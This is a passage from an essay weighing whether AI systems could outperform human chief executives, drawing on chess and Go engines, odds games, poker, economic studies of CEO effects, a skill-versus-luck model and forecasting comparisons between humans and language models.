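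Some strategic abilities keep developing for longer. An overview on VoxEU describes a game in which two players take turns choosing either 4 points each or 6 for themselves and 1 for the other. After two turns, each player has 8 points if both shared and 7 if both were selfish. Among participants with little interest in being generous, older ones were more likely to share in the first round, apparently because they saw that it would benefit them later. Giving something up now for a larger gain later is closer to long-term strategy than matching colours is.

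Many 12-year-olds can reason about simple games as well as adults, but adults have other advantages that matter for running a company. They know what a loan is and have seen colleagues lie. They are also physically stronger and can legally sign contracts. An AI system already has more written knowledge than any executive, but it has no body and no legal authority. Adults also have a good idea of what a child will do next because they used to be children, whereas AI systems have never been executives, although they have read a great deal by and about them. If AI does outclass executives, the gap will therefore probably look quite different from the one between adults and children.

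### What experts see

Herbert Simon applied the comparison between novices and experts to managers. In *Making Management Decisions* (1987), he argued that an experienced manager's intuition is like that of a chess grandmaster, who recognises a familiar pattern and knows what to do.

His evidence came from experiments with William Chase, which they published in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. At the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood in random places, the master did no better than the others. So he didn't have a better memory in general. He had learned to see groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, where the beginner saw single ones. Simon estimated that a master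 knows around 50,000 such patterns. (Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even in random positions.)

Barak and Edelman were sceptical of superhuman intuition that nobody can explain briefly, but human experts have a modest version of it. A system that had learned patterns from the histories of a hundred thousand companies might recognise a doomed acquisition the way a chess master recognises a weak king. However, expertise vanishes without familiar patterns, as the random positions showed, and a new technology may rearrange an industry in ways unlike anything in those histories.

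Researchers disagree about how people acquire such patterns. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) found that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with 3,400 for students who planned to become music teachers. It attributed most of the difference in skill to deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to correct weaknesses, with feedback. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies and found that practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions. The last figure comes from few studies with poor measures of performance, so it doesn't show that practice is useless at work. However, practice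 also explained more of the differences in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones, and management is relatively unpredictable.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about intuition. Kahneman had studied its errors, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't.

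Applied to business decisions, the two conditions give roughly the following picture.

| Decision | Regular environment? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices for thousands of goods in a shop | Yes | Within days |
| Bargaining with a supplier | Fairly | Soon, but the supplier won't reveal its lowest price |
| Appointing the head of a division | Partly | After a year or more |
| Buying another company | Partly | After several years |
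| Building a battery factory | Hardly | After five to ten years |

Only the shop's pricing decision meets both conditions, and it hardly counts as an executive decision because the shop can change its prices again next week. A chief executive's confidence about a factory is therefore weak evidence that it is a good idea. This lowers the standard an AI executive has to beat, but it also makes it harder for AI to learn to do so.

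AI could get around the second condition (enough chances to learn) more easily than the first (a regular environment). A chief executive may buy ten companies in a career and wait years for each result. An AI system could study thousands of past acquisitions with known results. It would probably gain most where the environment is fairly regular but one person sees too few cases, as with acquisitions and senior appointments. If the environment isn't regular, studying more cases would help little. Kahneman and Klein add that simple formulas often beat people when the evidence predicts outcomes only weakly, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts and a tired expert may not. An AI system wouldn't need great intelligence to gain that advantage.

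### From club player to world champion

People who expect AI to go far beyond the best executives often point to chess and Go. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to enter human tournaments, where it played like a modest club player. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. Titotal's blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* gives Stockfish 14, a free program from 2021, an Elo rating of about 3549 and the top human, Magnus Carlsen, 2853. With a gap of 696 points, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. It is about as far above him as he is above an ordinary master, although the comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

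Programs improved faster at Go than at chess. In 2008 a program needed a head start of nine stones to beat a professional. Eight years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1 with no head start. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from the rules and 4.9 million games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

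Go also shows that long experience doesn't guarantee people are close to the best possible performance. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a modern Go program to grade 5.8 million moves by professionals since 1950. The quality of play hardly changed until AlphaGo appeared, and then it rose. Professionals had studied the game full-time for generations and still missed ideas they could learn once a machine showed them. Executives might have missed useful ideas too, even if management looks much the same from one decade to the next.

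But a system that outplays every human on average can still have gross weaknesses. Researchers trained a program to look for mistakes in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and found that KataGo often failed to defend a large ring of its stones when an opponent slowly surrounded it. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. A supplier or competitor could look for a similar weakness in an AI executive, and might find, for example, that it always accepts a late delivery if the supplier blames a storm. Companies that used the same system would all have the same weakness.

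Rapid progress in chess and Go also depended on millions of practice games with clear results, and business, as Barak and Edelman argued, offers nothing similar. The two games therefore show that machines can far surpass the best humans at some tasks, but not that running a company is one of them.

### Playing without a queen

The two sides in chess normally start with equal forces, whereas companies compete with unequal resources. Games in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces show how far skill can make up for having fewer resources.

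titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, has by the Elo formula about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an ordinary game. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once the two sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and there was less left on the board with which to set traps. A rich company can do something similar by drawing a cleverer rival into a simple price war.

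When Stockfish started without two bishops instead, titotal won about half the games. When it started without a rook, which is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops, titotal needed about 50 games to win once. The rook starts in the corner and rarely helps until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Resources that a company can't use quickly, such as money tied up in land, may also be of little help against a more skilful rival.

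An extra piece is also worth less to someone who can't use it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster) but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong player, even when he gave up his queen. Cotra's eight-year-old would probably benefit just as little from her trillion dollars if she ran the company herself.

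These games understate what skill can do, because Stockfish isn't designed for them. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is far behind it doesn't favour moves that a human is likely to answer badly. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built by volunteers, and several people outside the main project have trained versions of it specifically to play with missing pieces. In fast games, according to the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now has to be close to an international master just to score evenly against Leela when it plays without a queen.

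The results in the table come from that post, Leela Chess Zero (2025), Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Times are per player, with the seconds added after each move.

| Leela gives up | Human opponents | Human's time | Leela's points | Humans' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
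| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 | 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s | 8 | 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Longer games | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Rook | World top 50 (average rating 2714) | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| Rook | Club players to international masters (average 2166) | 90 min + 30 s | 22 | 9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14 | 20 |

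The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead against the chess engine Leela. Only Xiong, one of the fastest grandmasters in the world, managed it, though several other grandmasters tried. Leela often played for blocked positions in which the human couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

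Players with 90 minutes did much better for their rating than players with three. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, the extra time is worth about 600 Elo points when Leela gives up a rook, which is nearly as much as Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. In slow games, Leela could probably break even against an international master after giving up a rook, or against a strong grandmaster after giving up a knight. Even with plenty of time, the humans had to play very precisely. In Jerusalem, everyone who used an extra rook to beat Leela scored at least 97% on a measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

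A chief executive deciding on a factory has months, so she is more like the players in Jerusalem than like Xiong. In a crisis, or when she has 200,000 reports to read, she is more like a blitz player. The odds games suggest that AI's advantage would be much larger when time is short, so estimates of the gap should state how much time the human gets.

Chess games in which the engine starts without its queen show that no fixed amount of skill makes up for the missing piece. Stockfish, though superhuman at ordinary chess, lost such a game to an amateur, while Leela, trained to play with this handicap, gives strong masters trouble. Leela is better at anticipating human mistakes. An AI executive running a small company would need similar knowledge of its larger rivals, but it couldn't gain that knowledge from a million practice games against them.

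The comparison with chess fails when either side can trade, because chess players can't exchange pieces for skill or use their skill to get extra pieces before the game. A large company that falls behind a cleverly run rival can buy the rival or use the same AI system, and a skilful executive who lacks capital can persuade investors to supply it. Differences in both resources and skill may therefore shrink quickly in business.

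### When the human partner stopped helping

Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing that people and programs play together. In 1998 he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where each player used a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. Ten games are too few to be strong evidence, but the result makes sense if the computers prevented the tactical mistakes that Kasparov was good at exploiting. AI advisers might narrow the gap between good and average executives in the same way.

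In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of humans and computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers, won it ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method, which relied on knowing which program to trust in each kind of position and when to make it look deeper. Similarly, the people who make the best use of an AI adviser may not be the most talented strategists.

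Such teams beat programs playing alone for some years, until the programs became so strong that human corrections mostly made the moves worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Humans could therefore still improve the programs' play for more than a decade after Deep Blue, even though they were the weaker players.

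Nobody knows how long human executives would remain useful to AI systems in business. Both partners in a human-computer chess team see the whole board, so the human could contribute only judgement, and had nothing to add once the program's judgement was better. A human executive may know things that no record contains, for example that the head of sales is about to leave because of a quarrel at dinner. Such knowledge could keep the executive useful to a system with much better judgement. This advantage would shrink if employees told the system such things themselves, and it would disappear sooner if the executive kept overruling the system's good decisions for bad reasons.

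### A closer game

Poker resembles business more than chess does in some respects. Players hide their cards, luck decides many hands, and more than two people sit at the table. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that a very good rate, but Brown and Sandholm had to use a statistical technique to remove much of the luck before they could detect it. An AI executive with a similar edge would be clearly better over thousands of decisions, but nobody would notice the difference in the 50 that a chief executive makes in ten years.

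Poker is still a limited comparison, because one player's gain is always another's loss, which isn't true of companies. It also has no employees, who may resign or work harder for a boss they like. A fair comparison would also need human opponents who are among the best at the job, with the same AI tools for routine work, and it would have to count money as well as wins.

Duplicate bridge reduces the role of luck by giving the same cards to players at different tables and comparing their results. For a similar comparison, researchers would have to give an AI and a human executive the same company, with the same staff, rivals and recessions, many times. They can restart a simulated company from the same position as often as they like, but they can't do this with a real company, which has only one chief executive at a time.

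## How much the best human executives differ from the rest

Economists can't rerun a company under a different chief executive, so they try to estimate how much the leader matters by studying companies whose leaders move, fall ill or die. If an excellent chief executive achieves little more than a mediocre one, it is harder to believe that an AI better than both would achieve much more. It still might, because human executives could differ little from one another and all fall far short of what is possible.

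### Managers who change companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed slightly more than 500 top managers who each worked for at least two of about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Managers who never move are no use for this purpose, because nobody can tell their habits apart from their company's. But if two companies both bought an unusual number of competitors while the same woman worked there, the appetite for acquisitions was probably hers. In simplified form, their equation is

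result = company + year + circumstances + manager + error.

The company term covers permanent differences between companies, and the circumstances are measured facts that change from year to year, such as a company's size. The manager term is what the two companies had in common while the same person worked at each.

Adding the manager terms to the equation raised the share of variation it explains by about 11 percentage points for the number of acquisitions and by more than 5 points for return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns. A manager at the 75th percentile raised return on assets by about 3 points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about 3.

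Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether boards had begun the changes before the manager arrived. They treated each manager as if they had joined the second company three years early, and found that its policies in those years hardly resembled the manager's earlier record. They still don't claim that the managers caused the differences, because boards choose whom to hire, and a company that has decided to grow by acquisition will look for somebody who has done it before.

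A later, more damaging test shows that the three-point figures are poor evidence of how much managers differ. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the analysis, found weaker effects, and then randomised the periods that managers had spent at companies. The manager effects should have vanished, but they were generally as strong as before. A likely reason is that good and bad years come in runs, so almost any five-year block looks as if a manager had affected the results.

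### When the chief executive falls ill or dies

Boards often replace a chief executive because they want change, which makes it hard to separate the new executive's influence from the board's plans. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tests whether chief executives have personal styles by using departures that happen for other reasons: deaths, illnesses and ordinary retirements. If chief executives do have personal styles, a company should change course unusually sharply when a new one takes over after such a departure.

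*Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), a working paper covering 8,615 listed companies from 1990 to 2007, found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures. The 2013 version found that the changes weren't unusually variable either, which suggests that much better and much worse successors weren't cancelling each other out in the average.

Policies did change abnormally after other departures, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that executives influence policy, in ways the board foresees when it hires them. Contrary to Bertrand and Schoar, they found that managers don't carry a style from one employer to the next.

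The study compares one competent chief executive with the next, so both may contribute a great deal even if it finds little difference between them. When a chief executive dies, for example, the board may promote the deputy he trained, and if the deputy makes the same decisions, nothing changes.

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied how companies perform when their chief executive is absent, by matching hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. The companies were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020). When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Other senior managers' hospital stays had about half as large an effect.

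Poor results might have made the executives ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis for illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress. Executives might also have waited for a quiet period before seeking treatment, so the researchers separately analysed the deadliest diseases, which few people would put off treating. The result held in both analyses. Losses were larger in fast-growing companies, in family firms and in industries with highly educated staff.

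People who go into hospital usually miss much more work than the days they spend there. Employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss 39 days of work in the year, compared with seven for those who aren't hospitalised. Suppose a ten-day stay keeps a chief executive away for 32 extra days, about a seventh of a working year, and that losses grow in proportion to the absence. A whole year without a chief executive would then cost about 3.5 points, or two fifths of normal profit. This estimate is very rough, because a company might find a good stand-in or collapse.

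It also measures the value of having a chief executive present rather than absent, not the gap between a good one and a better one. An AI executive would never be in hospital, but a company can get much of the benefit of uninterrupted leadership from a capable deputy.

### How much of the difference is luck

Since 1972, management scholars have tried to estimate how much of the variation in companies' yearly results is associated with who the chief executive is. They first remove the effects of the year, the industry and the company, then measure how much results still differ between executives' tenures. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) puts the most common estimate at around 15%.

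Their paper is a reply to Markus Fitza, who had found a share of 17.7% in 2014 and then replaced every company's return on assets with a random number. The executives still seemed to explain 13.3%, even though they could not have affected random numbers. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

Arithmetic explains most of this. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Giving every executive a separate average adds 2,228 adjustable numbers (3,627 minus 1,399) to an equation that already has one for each company. In random data, each added number explains about 1/20,348 of the variation by chance, so together they explain 10.9%. Quigley and Graffin got 11.0% when they ran the random test.

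They argue that Fitza read too much into his random data. All the variation in those data is luck, whereas in real companies a good part of it comes from the industry and the company, which leaves less luck to inflate the executives' share. A standard correction for the number of adjustable terms reduced that share from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data and from 11.0% to zero in the random data. They also tried a multilevel model, which estimates how widely executives vary as a group instead of giving each one a separate average. It put the executives' share at 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

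But neither method removes luck that lasts. A product developed under a chief executive's predecessor, for example, may improve the company's results throughout her tenure. Quigley and Graffin accept this, and mention that Mary Barra of General Motors inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches. But they seem wrong to expect such luck to cancel out over many executives because it hides some real differences and creates false ones. The estimate measures how widely results differ between tenures, and good and bad luck both widen that spread. If lasting luck is unrelated to skill, it will on average make the executive effect look larger than it is.

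Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. A newer technique, which compares executives with the circumstances they face, gives a much larger effect. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, broadly confirmed this in a bigger sample. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a model that allows for runs of good and bad years. They concluded that the much larger recent estimates are spurious and that Fitza's claim isn't justified either. Because the estimates vary so widely, a share of around a tenth is only a reasonable guess.

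Quigley and Graffin's figures also suggest how much of Bertrand and Schoar's three-point gap could be luck. In the multilevel model, the unexplained part of annual return on assets has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Bertrand and Schoar observed a typical manager for about ten years in total. If those years were independent, luck alone would put managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles about 2.4 points apart. If good years tended to come in runs, the gap would be wider.

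It also matters to a board whether anyone can identify good executives in advance. The seminar abstract *Contextualized CEO Effect* notes recent evidence that the executive effect is negligible when researchers test their models on new data. In the study it describes, adding text about executives' careers and companies explained a further 3.54 percentage points of the variation in new data. This modest gain suggests that some of what makes an executive right for a company is recorded in text that a machine can read.

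### Better management in weaving mills and call centres

Experiments below the executive level give clearer results, partly because researchers can choose which treatment each group gets. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. They randomly chose 11 to get five months of free help from an international consulting company, while the other six got only a one-month diagnosis. The consultants taught ordinary practices, such as recording why machines broke down, tracking defects and keeping the yarn store in order. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year.

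The firms could have done all this years earlier, but many owners hadn't heard of the practices or didn't believe they would pay. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still managed better than the others.

A 17% gain is large, and an AI adviser could probably teach the same practices for much less than a team of consultants. But the mills achieved it by adopting methods that well-run factories already use, so it shows the gap between bad and good management, not how much good management could improve. Still, the mills had competed with each other for years without finding these improvements, so well-run companies may be missing some too.

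In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton analysed daily output figures for more than 20,000 employees at a large American service company. Employees often changed supervisors, so the researchers could compare the same worker's output under different bosses. Replacing a supervisor from the worst tenth with one from the best tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine would, an increase of at least about 11%.

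These workers did repetitive tasks that a computer could count, so the effects of good supervision were visible within days. A chief executive's decisions may matter much more, since they affect the whole company, but their results are much harder to see. The study therefore can't show how much chief executives differ, though it gives strong reason to doubt that managers are interchangeable.

Boards may also be choosing from the wrong people. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned managers to several teams each and found large differences in how much they contributed. People who wanted to be in charge did worse than people picked at random, and skill at making economic decisions strongly predicted success. Nearly all chief executives wanted to be in charge. If the result holds for large companies,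 the best chief executive alive may be well short of the best a human could be, and another person could have achieved some of an AI system's lead over her.

### Why tiny differences earn large salaries

Large companies pay their chief executives as if talent mattered enormously. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier showed in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that this can happen even if the best executives are almost equally good. Their model works as follows:

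1. A more talented executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, which is the same for large and small companies.
2. That percentage is worth more money at a larger company, so the largest company outbids the others for the best executive, the second largest hires the second best, and so on.
3. Each executive earns more than the next one down by roughly the amount that the difference in their talent is worth at a company of that size:

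   difference in pay ≈ company's value × difference in talent.

4. Adding up these steps from the bottom of the ranking gives everyone's pay.

Gabaix and Landier used actual pay and company sizes to work out how much executives' talent varies. If the company with the 250th best executive replaced them with the best, its value would rise by only 0.016%. Yet the best would earn more than six times as much as the 250th. A 0.016% rise is $4 million at a company worth $25 billion and $80 million at one worth $500 billion.

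The figure compares only people near the top of the same population, so it doesn't show how much an organisation could gain from an AI executive. Where millions of people might have become executives, the best 250 are bound to be close together in talent, just as the 250 fastest sprinters are within a few tenths of a second of each other over 100 metres. Gabaix and Landier's model assumes that a company's value rises in proportion to its executive's talent, so in the model an agent with far more talent would raise that value far more. The model contains no information about how much talent an AI system would have, or whether that assumption would still hold.

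The model also measures only the talent that boards can recognise. Boards see too few decisions to tell skill from luck reliably, so they might well offer a very good executive and a good one similar pay. True differences among the top 250 could therefore be much larger than 0.016%. They could also be smaller, if executives use their influence over the board to get paid more than they are worth.

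In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos model a manager who has to decide what to pay attention to. In a complex environment, a manager who is slightly better at marketing than at production may spend nearly all her time on marketing, so small differences in expertise can lead two almost equally able managers to run very different companies. An AI executive with enough attention for both would have less reason to neglect production.

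### The test scores of Swedish chief executives

Sweden used to give nearly every young man an intelligence test for military service and scored it from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues linked the scores to the men's later careers. The table gives some of their averages, which Barak and Edelman reprinted to support their view.

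| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

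A score of 0.85 standard deviations above average is higher than that of about 80% of the population, which is good but not exceptional. The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as the doctors who outscored them. Boards could presumably have hired more intelligent people for that pay, which suggests that intelligence was not what they most needed.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. Swedish medical schools choose students mainly by grades and test results, so doctors would score highly whether or not treating patients requires it. Chief executives never had to pass such an exam. Among them, average scores also rise steadily with the size of the company, which is what one would expect if intelligence helped and larger companies could pay for more of it. (Larger companies may also just prefer people with better degrees.)

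*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, used three measures the Swedish army had taken of more than a million men: cognitive ability, height, and psychologists' interview ratings of qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability but in the top 5% for the three measures combined. So boards seem to select on several traits at once, or on things correlated with them. But the top 5% of a million men is 50,000 people, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden, so these traits leave most of the choice unexplained.

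Strict selection can produce such moderate scores. Suppose four independent traits, including intelligence, matter equally, and a board hires from the top one in a thousand by their sum. If the board could judge the sum perfectly, the people it hired would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. If its impression had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true sum, they would average 0.84, almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though intelligence would matter as much as any other trait and more of it would always help.

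This doesn't prove that boards choose this way, and the scores could also look the same if intelligence stopped helping beyond some point. The Swedish test is poorly suited to finding such a point because its top score, 9, covers roughly the cleverest 4% of men, so a very bright executive and a genius get the same score. An average also can't show whether extra intelligence helps at the top. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the results of executives with high and very high scores in similar companies, and account for the other traits that got them hired.

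### What a lead in skill does to results

The size of the executive effect and the size of an agent's lead can be put together in a simple model. Suppose an executive's result in a single year is

result = r × skill + √(1 − r²) × luck,

where skill, luck and the result are all in standard deviations, and skill and luck are independent. If r is 0.3, skill accounts for r², or 9%, of the variation in results. That lies between Fitza's 4 to 5% and Quigley and Graffin's 22%.

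Suppose an AI system with a skill of +5 competes with a human executive at +2, who is better than about 98% of her peers. The AI system's average lead is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Their luck is independent, so the difference between their results has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.91), or about 1.35. The lead is therefore about 0.67 standard deviations, and if the differences follow a bell curve, the AI system wins in about 75% of years.

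Over ten years, the expected lead grows tenfold, but independent luck spreads the totals out by only √10, or about 3.2 times. The lead is now 2.1 times the standard deviation, so the AI system comes out ahead in about 98% of ten-year totals. The result depends on how much skill matters:

| r | Share of variation due to skill | AI system ahead after one year | AI system ahead after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
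| 0.1 | 1% | 58% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

So even if chance dominates every year, a big enough lead in skill would eventually show. The low share of variation that Fitza attributes to executives may just mean that the executives researchers can observe are too similar, or in office too briefly, for their skill to stand out, so it doesn't prove that much greater skill would be wasted.

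The ten-year figures are too optimistic if luck carries over from year to year. If r is 0.3 and the luck in any two years of a tenure has a correlation of 0.5, for instance because an inherited product keeps selling, the AI system would lead after ten years only about 82% of the time. If luck were the same every year, ten years of results would be no more informative than one.

The best human is also well above a skill of +2. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of the 3,627 chief executives in Quigley and Graffin's sample would be at about +3.6. The AI system would beat that executive in about 62% of single years and 84% of ten-year totals, if r is 0.3 and luck is independent.

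All of these figures assume that extra skill keeps improving results at the same rate, even at +5. On a bell curve, only one person in 3.5 million is at +5 or above, so nobody has measured what such skill would do for a company. Yudkowsky expects better thinking to keep improving results far beyond the level of the best people, while Barak and Edelman expect the gains to level off. If skill stopped helping at +3, an AI system at +5 would do no better than a human at +3, and would beat the executive at +2 in only 59% of single years and 76% of ten-year totals.

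The disagreement is much larger when measured in money. After Quigley and Graffin removed the most extreme results, the return on assets in their data averaged 4.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If the line continues, the AI system's lead of 0.9 standard deviations over the executive at +2 is worth almost 7 points of return on assets a year, which is more than the average company's profit. If the line stops at +3, the lead is worth about 2.3 points.

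## How far ahead human and AI forecasters can see

The limits of skill are easier to study in forecasting than in running companies, because people and AI systems can answer the same hundreds of questions and learn within months who was right. Executives also have to forecast. A carmaker that builds a battery factory is betting on demand, subsidies and the price of lithium several years ahead. If nobody can forecast that far ahead, a system that beats everyone at three-month forecasts may be no better than a human executive at deciding whether to build the factory.

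### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that lithium will cost more in a year than today. If the price rises, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

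If the real chance of the event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If lithium really has a 70% chance of rising, the analyst can expect a score of 0.22, of which 0.01 comes from the analyst's own error and 0.21 from chance. A perfect forecaster with the same information would still expect to score 0.21, so greater intelligence could lower the score by only 0.01. To do much better, a forecaster would need new information that moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

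### Experts and superforecasters

From the 1980s until 2003, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

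Those experts had not earned their positions by forecasting well. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence agency funded a forecasting tournament in which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers picked out the most accurate 2% of several thousand volunteers and called them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

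This lead could extend to longer horizons in two ways. If skill adds a fixed amount of time, as in the model of doubling errors, a superforecaster looking five years ahead does as well as an ordinary forecaster looking about four years and four months ahead. If skill multiplies the horizon by five, she does as well as an ordinary forecaster looking one year ahead. The first kind of lead would barely help with the factory decision, while the second would help a lot. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so its result can't show which kind superforecasters have.

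### Thirty projects on Kickstarter

Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, set a task closer to business. Forecasters had to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, where the public helps to pay for products before they reach the market. Each project was seeking at least $10,000 and had launched after the training data of every model ended, so no model could have memorised the results. The researchers collected the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, and put them online before the results were known.

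People and models read the same anonymised summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages. The summaries described the product, the team and the risks, but left out the project's name and the money raised so far.

About twenty language models took part, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude and Grok 4 as well as smaller open models. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers recruited 346 managers through the survey site Prolific, had each make three comparisons, and combined the results into one ranking. Three MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting ranked all 30 projects on paper. They worked on camera and without any technology, and each earned $400, with another $400 for the best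 of them.

The researchers scored the rankings in three ways. Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of projects ranked in the right order. Value capture is the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, divided by the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Value capture |
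|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

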